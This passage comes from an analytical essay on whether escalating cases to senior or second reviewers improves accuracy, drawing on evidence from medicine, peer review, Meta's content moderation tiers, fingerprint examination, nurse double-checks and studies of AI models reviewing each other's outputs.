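Much of the review measured whether doctors knew about new treatments and followed guidelines on screening and prescribing. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that older doctors may be better diagnosticians or have better judgement in complex cases, and that nobody had tested this rigorously. This gap matters for escalation because complex cases are the ones organisations escalate. One study in the review came closer to testing diagnosis. It gave 278 psychiatrists written cases, and the odds of correctly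 recognising depression were about 40% lower for every ten extra years of age or practice. But this was a single study of a common condition.

The review also mostly compared qualified doctors with one another, so it offers little evidence on the difference between a trainee and a doctor with five years' experience. In one of the two studies that found a rise and then a fall, doctors who had been in practice for 6 to 15 years gave the best care. Extra years of experience may well matter only early in a career.

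Software engineering offers a test closer to checking AI outputs. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review code that managed employees' holidays. The researchers had planted one of two security flaws in it. One was SQL injection, a textbook weakness that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The other let an employee "buy" a negative number of days off and receive money for them.

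Reviewers did better if they had reviewed code more often in the past year or said they thought about security when writing code. Years of professional experience did not predict success. The kind of flaw mattered more than any of these traits. 52 of 80 reviewers found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 found the negative number. Even after the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability, 60 of the 146 never found it. The statistical model included over 20 factors and fairly few people, so it could have missed a modest benefit from years of experience, though it did detect the benefit of recent practice.

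### Rank

Scientific journals ask researchers to judge whether submitted papers are sound, and often use both professors and junior academics as reviewers. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) studied 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who wrote 2,856 reviews in four years. The journal's editors rate every review from 1 to 5.

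Academic rank did not predict the quality of a review, and neither did having led a funded research project or taken a course in critical appraisal. Reviewers at university-run hospitals did somewhat better than those at other teaching hospitals. Reviewers with ten years' experience or less had 1.66 times the odds of writing an acceptable review, before adjustment for other characteristics. The paper's abstract lists youth among the significant predictors after adjustment, but the detailed results do not, so the evidence that less experienced reviewers do better is weak. All the characteristics together predicted quality barely better than chance.

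Callaham and Tercier also summarised four earlier studies of journal reviewers, none of which found that academic rank improved reviews. In the oldest, at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders in their field produced the lowest proportion of good reviews and were the most likely to decline to review. Callaham and Tercier speculate that younger reviewers may be more motivated and have fewer competing duties. If so, senior academics could be just as capable but spend less effort on each paper, and an organisation that relies on them would still get worse reviews.

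These results are limited because the editors rated the quality of each review rather than counting the errors the reviewer caught. The journal also stops using reviewers who regularly score 1 or 2, so only 7% of the reviews in the study were unsatisfactory. Rank might help to predict who would fail badly in a wider group, even though it does not distinguish between reviewers who have already proved adequate.

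Callaham later followed everyone who reviewed more than one paper for the journal between 1994 and 2008, which avoids comparing one generation with another. According to Science News' *Peer review*, the reviewers got worse with experience, differing mainly in how fast they declined. Editors' standards might have risen over those 14 years, which would look like a decline among reviewers. But the data provide no evidence that reviewing more papers makes people better at it.

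This last result seems to conflict with the pathology and code review studies, in which people with more current practice did better. Repetition evidently improves some kinds of judgement but not others.

### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers a plausible explanation. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. Despite their different views of experts, they mostly agreed, and concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be predictable enough that what the expert can observe is a reliable guide to what is true or what will happen. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice, with prompt and clear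 feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Researchers found that some could recognise a life-threatening infection in a baby before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Through detailed interviews, the researchers identified the signs the nurses were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The signs did indicate infection, and the nurses soon learned from the test results whether they had been right.

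Kahneman, by contrast, did not become skilled at his early work as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt that he knew each candidate and could foresee how they would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained convinced of his judgment in each new case, a feeling he named the illusion of validity. Feedback could not make him skilled because the assessments contained little that predicted success. His experience supports the paper's warning that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, which is a problem for any organisation that promotes people who sound sure of themselves.

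The two conditions help explain much of the evidence on seniority. Invasive breast cancer usually has clear visual signs, and pathologists rarely misclassify it. Atypia lies on a continuum between benign tissue and cancer, so its signs are less regular. Pathologists also get poor feedback on it, because if they wrongly diagnose atypia and the patient stays healthy, the extra monitoring or treatment may appear to have worked. This makes it hard for them to learn from their mistakes, and it also kept Elmore and colleagues from using patients' later health to judge whether diagnoses were correct.

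Journal reviewers have even less to learn from. They may see the editor's decision and the other reviewers' comments, but if they miss a serious flaw, years can pass before anyone notices, if anyone ever does. Doctors who fall behind on treatments, by contrast, may have learned well when they trained, but the correct answer has since changed.

Even with predictable signs and good feedback, people still make errors because they apply their knowledge inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose psychiatric patients from their personality test scores. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how that person weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same answer to the same scores every time. A second reader can cancel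 out some of the first reader's inconsistency, which is another reason adding a reader of equal skill can help.

### Fast and slow feedback on AI outputs

The two conditions suggest that senior reviewers will be more accurate on some AI outputs than on others. For example, when an AI system writes small changes to a company's software, a change that breaks something may fail automated tests within minutes or lead customers to complain the same day. An engineer who reviews dozens of these changes a week can learn which kinds look correct but fail. A senior engineer with plenty of current practice is therefore probably better than a novice at spotting functional faults. There is less reason to expect this of a head of engineering who no longer reviews code.

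The company has to make sure that reviewers hear about failures in the changes they approved. If one team approves the changes and another repairs the failures, the approvers may repeat the same mistakes for years. An engineer's skill also may not extend to other faults in the same code, so an engineer can be an expert on whether AI-written code runs but a poor judge of whether it is secure. The holiday system in the experiment by Braz and colleagues would work normally for every honest employee, so a reviewer who approved it might not learn of the flaw until somebody exploited it.

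Reviewers get little feedback when they check an AI system that recommends which job applicants to reject. If the company rejects a good candidate, that person finds work elsewhere and the company never learns of the mistake. If it hires a weak one, the problem may take a year to show and could have other causes, such as a bad manager. Applications also reveal only a little about how someone will perform. A recruiter with 20 years' experience has had few chances to discover which of their judgements were wrong, and may have gained confidence without gaining accuracy. Escalating doubtful applications to that recruiter would settle them, but there is little reason to expect better decisions.

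An organisation can create some of the missing feedback. It could interview a random sample of the applicants that the AI system rejected, without telling the interviewers which applicants those are. It could also plant known errors among the outputs and record who finds them. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* gave 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones an AI system really makes, and the organisation would have to renew them as the system changed. But such a test measures evaluative ability directly, and the organisation could use the results to choose who reviews escalated cases, whatever their rank or length of service.

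## Time and information: what higher tiers of content moderation add

A higher tier may make better decisions than the first even if its members have no better judgement, because they see more of each case and have longer to study it. In the experiments on biopsies and skin lesions, all the pathologists worked from the same slides, so extra information could not explain why one group did better. But in most organisations the senior reviewer also gets a fuller file. For example, radiologists who settle disputed mammograms can consult the patient's earlier images. People can then easily credit the reviewer's judgement with an improvement that came from the extra information.

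Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts break a platform's rules. It is a useful test of escalation because reviewers at different tiers have very different amounts of time and information, and may apply different rules. It also involves checking AI outputs, since software makes many of the first decisions. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (December 2022) describes one such system in detail. The Board is an outside body that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

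### One post, tier by tier

Suppose a journalist posts a Facebook video of a minister threatening protesters, with a Swahili caption condemning him. The post is within the rules because it reports a threat instead of making one.

Software checks the post almost at once and wrongly flags it as a threat. It may detect the threat but miss the condemnation, especially in a language on which Meta has trained it less. In 2022 Meta was taking action against content about 100 million times a day. Giving each case one minute of human attention would have required more than 200,000 people working eight-hour days, and Meta says it has thousands of reviewers.

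Any front-line reviewer who sees the post may be a contractor without the training or internal tools of Meta's own staff. Even a front-line reviewer who understood the video perfectly would lack some of the powers that specialised teams have. Only those teams may apply rules that depend on context, such as the ban on violent threats against law enforcement officials. Only they can keep up a rule-breaking post because it is newsworthy or because removing it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

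For most users, Meta would now remove the post. It holds off if the journalist is on a list of protected accounts, or if a ranking program flags the removal as a likely and serious mistake. The post then goes to a regional team that knows the language and the country. In 2022 the team aimed to decide within 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. If the team found nothing wrong, the post stayed up. If the team didn't get to a post that the ranking program had flagged, Meta removed the post after two to four days without the extra review.

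When the regional team found that a listed account had broken the rules, the case went to Meta's Early Response Team, which could apply every rule and exception. But this team had no language or regional expertise, so it relied on the regional team for translations and background. It could pass the hardest cases to policy specialists, who took advice from legal, communications and public policy staff. The final step was to send a case to Meta's leadership. Rewriting the rules is a separate job, done by Meta's content policy team.

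Posts from listed accounts waited more than five days on average for a final decision. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Much of this time may have been spent in a queue, so a long wait does not mean that a reviewer examined the post carefully.

If Meta removes the post, the journalist can usually appeal within the company. Someone then reviews the post again, but not always with more context. In one case the Board describes, several human reviewers, one after another, wrongly decided against an Indigenous artist's post that was countering hate.

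The last tier is outside the company. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to a certified settlement body without going to court. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms. It gives the platform 30 days to send the disputed content and then judges whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. Its decisions took 65 days on average and are not binding, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

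The journalist could also appeal to the Oversight Board. The Board's rules give it 90 days to decide, though Engadget reported that it often took longer in 2022. The Board can question Meta and invite public comments. It checks Meta's decision against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. Its ruling on a post binds Meta, but it can only recommend changes to Meta's rules, as Dawn explains.

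### When Meta changes its own mind

Meta often reverses a decision before the Oversight Board rules on it. In 2025 it restored two posts that reported a speech about protesters by Kenya's interior minister, after the Board alerted it to the users' appeals, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. It also removed a comment that it had earlier left up, which said that Romani people "should not exist". The Board can publish a short summary decision on such a case. One from 2026 covers five posts that Meta had taken down for containing slurs, although the users had applied the words to themselves or meant them positively.

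These reversals are common. Meta concluded it had been wrong in 32 of the 50 cases the Board was considering in 2022, according to Gizmodo. Summary decisions made up 29 of the Board's 53 decisions in 2023 and 19 of its 53 in 2024 (Oversight Board, 2024; Meta, *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*).

In each case Meta reversed its own decision without being overruled, which suggests that a closer look can correct a decision even when the same company makes it. But the employee who looks again is probably not the one who decided first, and may have more training and be free to consider context when applying the rules. That employee also knows that the Board is watching, which gives Meta a reason to concede a weak case quietly. The reversals therefore show that Meta could find these mistakes without an outside judge, but not that its front-line reviewers would have found them with the same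 file.

Dispute bodies in the EU see something similar. User Rights, a body based in Berlin, sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider before a ruling. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. The user's explanation is new information, but every platform receives one, so differences in willingness to reconsider probably explain much of the gap.

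### Why the reversal rates do not measure ordinary moderation

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU had appealed internally by early 2026, according to the European Commission. Reviewers outside the platforms reversed larger shares.

| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms, on internal appeal | Start of the Digital Services Act to early 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
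| EU dispute bodies (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Oversight Board | 2023 | 53 | About 90% |

As with veterans' appeals, people challenge only some decisions, and those are far from typical. A platform can therefore have a high reversal rate even if its decisions are highly accurate overall, so reversal rates of 30% to 90% don't show how often platforms make the wrong decision. The experience of appeals courts also gives reason to doubt that every reversal is correct.

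Some of the selection is deliberate. The Oversight Board received almost 400,000 appeals in 2023, according to Social Media Today, and chose a few dozen that raised important questions. Its 90% reversal rate also appears to include cases that Meta had already conceded. If so, about 48 of the 53 decisions were reversals, and Meta had conceded 29 of those. That would leave 24 contested cases, and the Board overruled Meta in about 19 of them, or 79%.

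Three civil society groups that look for hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the cases in which Appeals Centre Europe's reviewers saw the content. The Centre sided with them 68% of the time. The groups are evidently good at finding posts that break the rules, but we can't tell from their success rate how many such posts the platforms miss.

Many other disputes end by default. When a platform fails to send the content in time, Appeals Centre Europe can decide in the user's favour without seeing it. It did so in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, or 72%. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise its reversal rate from 59% to 88%. Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. Platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and the Centre reversed only 35% of those. Those cases may not be typical either, but they give no reason to assume that the platform was wrong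 whenever it failed to reply.

User Rights has the same difficulty. It found against the platform in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings but in 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. Eder and colleagues argue that such figures show the need for outside review, though two of them work for User Rights and have an interest in that conclusion.

Other reversals occur because the higher tier applied a different rule. A specialist who restores a post as newsworthy uses an exception that the first reviewer could not use. The rules can also change between cases. In 2025 the Oversight Board considered videos of teachers hitting children and recommended a new exception to Meta's rules on child abuse and nudity. If Meta adopts the exception and leaves up a video like one it removed before, the moderator who removed the earlier video may still have applied the old rule correctly.

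Having well-informed reviewers check a random sample of decisions would give a better estimate of the error rate. The Board recommended that Meta continuously audit a representative sample of its automated removals in this way. In one of its progress tables, the Board lists the proposal among those that Meta said it had adopted or already followed, without publishing evidence.

### Cross-check: extra review for prominent accounts

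Meta's cross-check programme, which supplied the extra tiers in the journalist's case, comes close to testing this premise because it gave selected posts more time and context than others. It began in 2013, and by October 2021 its lists covered about 660,000 users, pages and other accounts, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. They included politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. The Wall Street Journal revealed in September 2021 how the programme shielded influential users, and Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice.

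The Board concluded that cross-check served Meta's business more directly than it served human rights. Meta prioritized accounts partly by the seniority of the executive who would have to deal with a mistake. The United States and Canada supplied 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Posts also stayed visible during the review, when most people were likely to see them. The footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of someone without their consent, and it drew 56 million views before Meta removed it.

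The sequence of reviews also favoured leaving posts up, because it ended as soon as one reviewer found a post acceptable. Suppose every reviewer is right about 90% of harmless posts and 90% of harmful ones, and that reviewers' errors are unrelated. With one extra review, Meta would remove 10% of the harmless posts that the software had flagged and leave up 10% of the harmful ones. With two, it would remove only 1% of the harmless posts but leave up 19% of the harmful ones. This shift would occur even if the second reviewer had no more time, information or skill than the first. Meta told the Board that it preferred to err towards leaving cross-checked content up because of "the perception of censorship".

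Meta judged the programme by its reversal rate, which ranged from 30% to 90% for listed accounts over different periods. For posts chosen by the ranking program, the rate was about 80% in February 2022 and 70% that spring. The Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many reversals were corrections rather than favours to important users.

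According to its published reply, Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations fully and 15 partly. It rejected five, including proposals to label protected accounts publicly and to report how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review. According to the Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, by mid-2023 Meta had cleared the backlog for listed accounts and cut the time to a decision by 96% for nine cases in ten. A cut of that size would reduce a five-day wait to about five hours. Meta also cut 55% of a separate list of automatic exemptions from certain rules, and promised to use reviewers who speak the relevant language wherever possible.

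In March 2025 Meta consulted the Oversight Board about extending cross-check to more users. One result, according to Turner (2025) in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority. This is more like the panels of pathologists than escalation, because it adds reviewers without requiring any of them to be senior. Meta still sends highly sensitive content, such as posts about activism and journalism, to its most specialised reviewers.

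### A fair test

To find out whether higher tiers do better because of time and information, an organisation could give first-tier reviewers everything the seniors have and compare the results. It would draw a random sample of cases and assign each one to four groups. Some first-tier and some senior reviewers would work with the usual first-tier file and time limit. Others from both tiers would get the senior's file and time, and permission to apply the same rules. Nobody would see an earlier verdict. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

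| Share of cases decided correctly | First tier's file and time | Senior's file, time and rules |
|---|---|---|
| First-tier reviewers | 70% | 85% |
| Senior reviewers | 74% | 90% |

Of the 20-point gap between the two tiers at their normal work (70% versus 90%), better working conditions account for 15 or 16 points and the seniors' skill for only 4 or 5. If the first-tier reviewers had stayed at 70% with the fuller file, the conclusion would be that only the seniors knew how to use it. A fifth group, with more time but no more information, would show whether time or information matters.

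A separate panel of Swahili speakers who know the country's politics could establish the correct decision on the journalist's video by studying the post at length, without knowing who had decided what. Cases that divide the panel should be counted separately, because they may have no correct answer. The test would also need nearly 700 independent judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 85% and 90% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level.

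If Meta's reply to the Board is right, first-tier reviewers would gain little from the senior's file. Meta said it had not let larger groups of reviewers apply the rules on context because the quality and consistency of their decisions suffered. But it gave no figures, and the decline could have come from too little training or time rather than a lack of ability. Lower consistency also doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, since a large group will usually disagree more than a small one even if its members are equally good.

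Most organisations could not afford to spend as long on every case as a senior reviewer spends on an escalated one. Escalation reserves the extra time for doubtful cases, but the person who handles them need not be senior. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI answers, spending ten more minutes on each of the 160 flagged ones would take about 27 hours, whoever did the work. If first-tier reviewers did nearly as well as seniors when given the same time and information, the organisation could pass each flagged answer, with the full file, to a second first-tier reviewer.

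## Independence: whether the senior reviewer judges afresh

A senior reviewer's verdict adds evidence only if it could easily have differed from the first reviewer's. If it only repeats the first verdict, it adds nothing, even when the senior reviewer has skill, time and a full file. People often treat agreement between two reviewers as two pieces of evidence even when the second verdict was unlikely to differ.

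A second review is informed if the reviewer knows the first reviewer's verdict, and blind otherwise. Two reviews are independent if a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely. An organisation can make a review blind by hiding the first verdict, but this does not guarantee independence. Two reviewers who have never spoken may still make correlated errors if they work from the same incomplete file or face a case that would mislead almost anyone.

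### How shared mistakes weaken a second review

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of faulty outputs, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, their misses are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *r*·*m*(1 − *m*).

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, the two together miss 4% when *r* is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 20, and the second finds 16, 8 or none of those, respectively.

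The same formula applies to false alarms, which matter more when the senior reviewer sees only flagged cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI answers, a senior reviewer no more skilled than the first tier upheld 9 of the first tier's 90 false alarms when the two tiers' errors were unrelated, and all 90 when their errors were identical. If *r* were 0.5, the senior reviewer would uphold about 50.

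Reviewers' misses are somewhat correlated because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of all faults are so obvious that nobody misses them, and that each reviewer misses 40% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall. Even if two reviewers work separately and their misses on the hard faults are unrelated, both will miss 16% of the hard faults, or 8% of all faults. That is twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent across all faults, and corresponds to an *r* of 0.25.

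A slightly weaker second reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one if their misses overlap less with the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 of 100 faults. Anna would miss only 15, but all 15 are among those 20. Ben would miss 25, but his misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's. Of the 20 faults the first reviewer missed, Anna would find 5 and Ben about 15.

This advantage depends on how the organisation combines the verdicts. If it acts on every fault that either reviewer finds, Ben is the better choice, provided he doesn't raise many more false alarms than Anna. If the second verdict replaces the first, as it often does in escalation, Anna is the better choice because she misses 15 faults and Ben misses 25.

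### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared images of it with other countries. The FBI's computer searched a database covering more than 47 million people and listed 20 candidates. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, wrongly decided that the print matched the fourth candidate, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield.

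FBI rules required a second examiner to verify the match. The US Department of Justice Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes how this happened. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who was working on contract. Massey waited for Mayfield's original inked prints and then confirmed the match. Wieners also agreed, but without doing a complete examination himself. Another unit chief then did a "peer review", which checked only that the report had the right format and contents.

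Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time for a full comparison, and neither was an official verifier.

In April the Spanish police told the FBI that they disagreed. The FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" and did not ask a new examiner to look. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man (Ryan, 2006, *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, ABC News).

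Massey and Wieners knew that Green had already declared a match. Wieners admitted that this biased him because he thought highly of Green and Massey, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*. He outranked Green, but his rank did not protect him from deferring. An international panel of seven fingerprint experts concluded that knowing Green's verdict had "tainted" both men's examinations.

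The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to say this about Massey. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes. But colleagues said he would not let another examiner's verdict sway him, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. Kenneth Moses, an outside expert appointed by the court, made the same mistake, although he had no reason to protect the FBI. The prints were also unusually alike. As many as ten features of the print from the bag matched both Mayfield's finger and the Algerian man's.

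Moses's mistake shows that the error could happen without pressure from colleagues. But he too knew the FBI's verdict, so we can't conclude that a blind reviewer would have made the same mistake. He later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Everyone known to have confirmed the match after Green knew that someone else had already made it.

The laboratory's record gives another reason to doubt that its verifiers judged afresh. Examiners said verifiers very rarely declined to confirm a match. Any disagreement would have gone to the unit chief, Wieners, but he had not had to settle one since taking the post in 2001, even though his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may simply have been careful, but research on examiners working separately suggests that they should disagree more often than that.

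### How often fingerprint examiners repeat a mistake

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They chose difficult pairs and took the non-matching ones from searches of the FBI database, the kind of search that had produced Mayfield's name.

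The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of about 0.1%. An average of 23 people examined each pair, so other examiners had well over 100 chances to repeat one of the six errors, but none did. Ulery and colleagues conclude that blind verification should be highly effective at catching false matches.

The opposite mistake, ruling out a true match, was much more common. Examiners did this in 7.5% of the matching pairs they compared, or 5.3% if the total includes prints they thought too poor to compare. If these mistakes were independent, two examiners would both wrongly rule out about 0.3% of true matches. Ulery and colleagues estimate that the real figure is 0.85%, about three times as high. In the formula above, this corresponds to an *r* of about 0.11. Some prints were distorted in ways that misled many examiners, and 15 of the 18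 who saw one such pair wrongly ruled it out.

Later research gives similar results. A follow-up by the same team, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, estimated that a blind second examiner would repeat 19% of wrong exclusions. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they repeated about 30% of their own wrong exclusions. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested 156 examiners using a newer FBI database. Other examiners repeated 15% of wrong exclusions and, again, no false matches.

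These studies suggest that four examiners working blind would very rarely make the same false match. They do not prove that knowing the earlier verdict caused the Mayfield error. The prints in that case were extraordinarily similar, and the case became famous because every safeguard failed. Ulery and colleagues also found that examiners often disagreed about whether a true match was clear enough to declare. In 4.8% of decisions on matching pairs, an examiner did not declare a match although most others did. Routine prints may be easier than the ones in the study, and some disagreements may never have reached Wieners, but it is still surprising that he saw none.

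Comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases provide more direct evidence on blinding. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes the only study of verification in this field. The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher if that examiner did not know the first conclusion, and the difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study shows that knowing an earlier conclusion changes what people decide. But it used real cases with unknown answers, so some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes rather than corrections.

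### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse gives the answer, for example by asking "That's five milligrams, isn't it?", and the second confirms it.

Most checks seem to be primed. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found insufficient and mixed evidence that double-checking reduces errors. In one of those studies, by Westbrook and colleagues, only about 1% of checks were fully independent, and primed checks had no significant benefit. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two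 nurses and 2.98 with one, a reduction of 29%. An independent checker who caught 80% of the errors left by the first nurse would have cut the rate to about 0.6.

Checks may also fail when the stakes are high. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched teams practise emergency treatment of children. The double-check caught none of the 29 errors it could have caught before the drug reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but missed the mistake.

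One possible reason is that each nurse relies on the other. Zhao and colleagues warn that double-checking can spread responsibility and reduce each person's attention, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Less attention can cancel the benefit of a second check even if the two people's mistakes are independent. If one careful reviewer misses 20% of errors, but two who rely on each other each miss 45%, together they still miss about 20%.

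Many nurses lack time and staff, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from relying on a colleague. Some nurses think the second check is pointless. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", but this reasoning fails if the dose was wrong on Wednesday.

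A machine's result can also influence the person checking it. The international panel in the Mayfield case thought the power of the computer match had helped make Green expect a match. In the United States, a national ballistics database sends examiners possible links between crimes with a notice that the lead "must be confirmed" by a trained examiner, which Scurich and Albright consider highly suggestive. These examples concern expectations more than effort, but either could lead to automation bias. Being told that the first reader was an AI may also affect a second reader.

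### When AI models review AI outputs

An AI model can review work without knowing who produced it or what an earlier reviewer thought. But a model that reviews its own work in a new session still has the same training, so the review may be blind without being independent. Using a different model might help.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 pieces of work in Korean, ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then inserted five errors into each, 150 in total. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 reviewed the work in 900 sessions under ten conditions.

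The main comparison gave each pair of reviewers only the finished work, without the original request.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in separate new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

(One session failed, so the last row covers 29 pieces of work. On those 29, the mixed pair found 82 errors, or 56.6%.)

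The mixed pair clearly found more errors than two Claude reviews, but its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. It found 64 errors alone, while Claude found 56, 37 and 29 in its three runs, the best of which was used in the main comparison. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a more capable one. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

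Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to miss the same errors. Of the 150 errors, both models found 35, only one model found 50, and both missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 96 errors between them instead of 85. These figures imply a correlation between their misses of about *r* = 0.31, probably in part because some errors were harder to find than others.

Changing the model seems to have mattered more than hiding the conversation in which Claude produced the work. Two Claude reviews in new sessions shared 52% of the errors that either one found. The overlap was 60% between a new session and one that continued the original conversation, and 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4. Differences in how many errors each reviewer found could also affect these figures.

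The data have other weaknesses. Song was the only author and excluded 14 failed sessions. Song also excluded one run of 30 self-reviews because an audit could not confirm that its findings were unedited model output. The remaining same-model records, on which the main comparison relies, also lack the raw output needed to check them. An automatic scorer compared the reviews with a Korean answer key, but 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's best run were in English, so Claude may have received too little credit. On the other hand, Claude may recognise an error it inserted deliberately more easily than one it made because it believed something false. If so, the experiment could understate the value of a different model.

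Review by a different model can also make the work worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewing model could not run the code, but its version of the solution replaced the original.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
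| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it repaired 26 and broke 5. As with Anna and Ben, letting a weaker reviewer make the final decision can do more harm than good. GPT-5.5 also improved its own solutions considerably, so a second review can help even when the same model does it.

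More capable models may also be less independent of one another. Song cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

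This makes agreement between models less reassuring. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. About 4% of the answers they agree on are wrong if *r* is 0, and about 9% if *r* is 0.5. An organisation that escalates only disagreements would never send those wrong answers to a person. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, since open-ended tasks offer more ways to be wrong, but models from different companies also tended to miss the same errors in Song's experiment.

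### What blind review costs

Hiding the first verdict is difficult because senior reviewers who see only flagged cases know that somebody suspected a fault in every one. Ulery and colleagues likewise argue that fingerprint verification is truly blind only if the verifier sees a mixture of conclusions and not just matches. In the example of 1,000 AI answers, an organisation could mix the 160 flagged answers with 160 unflagged ones, but this would double the senior reviewer's work. Houston's crime laboratory began blind verification of firearms cases in 2015 but, according to *Blind testing in firearms*, used it on only one case a month.

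Blind review can also withhold useful information. In the same example, 44% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers, so a reviewer has good reason to be more suspicious of flagged answers. The first reviewer may also have found a relevant document or noticed which step looks wrong. Without the first reviewer's notes, a senior reviewer may waste time or miss the problem.

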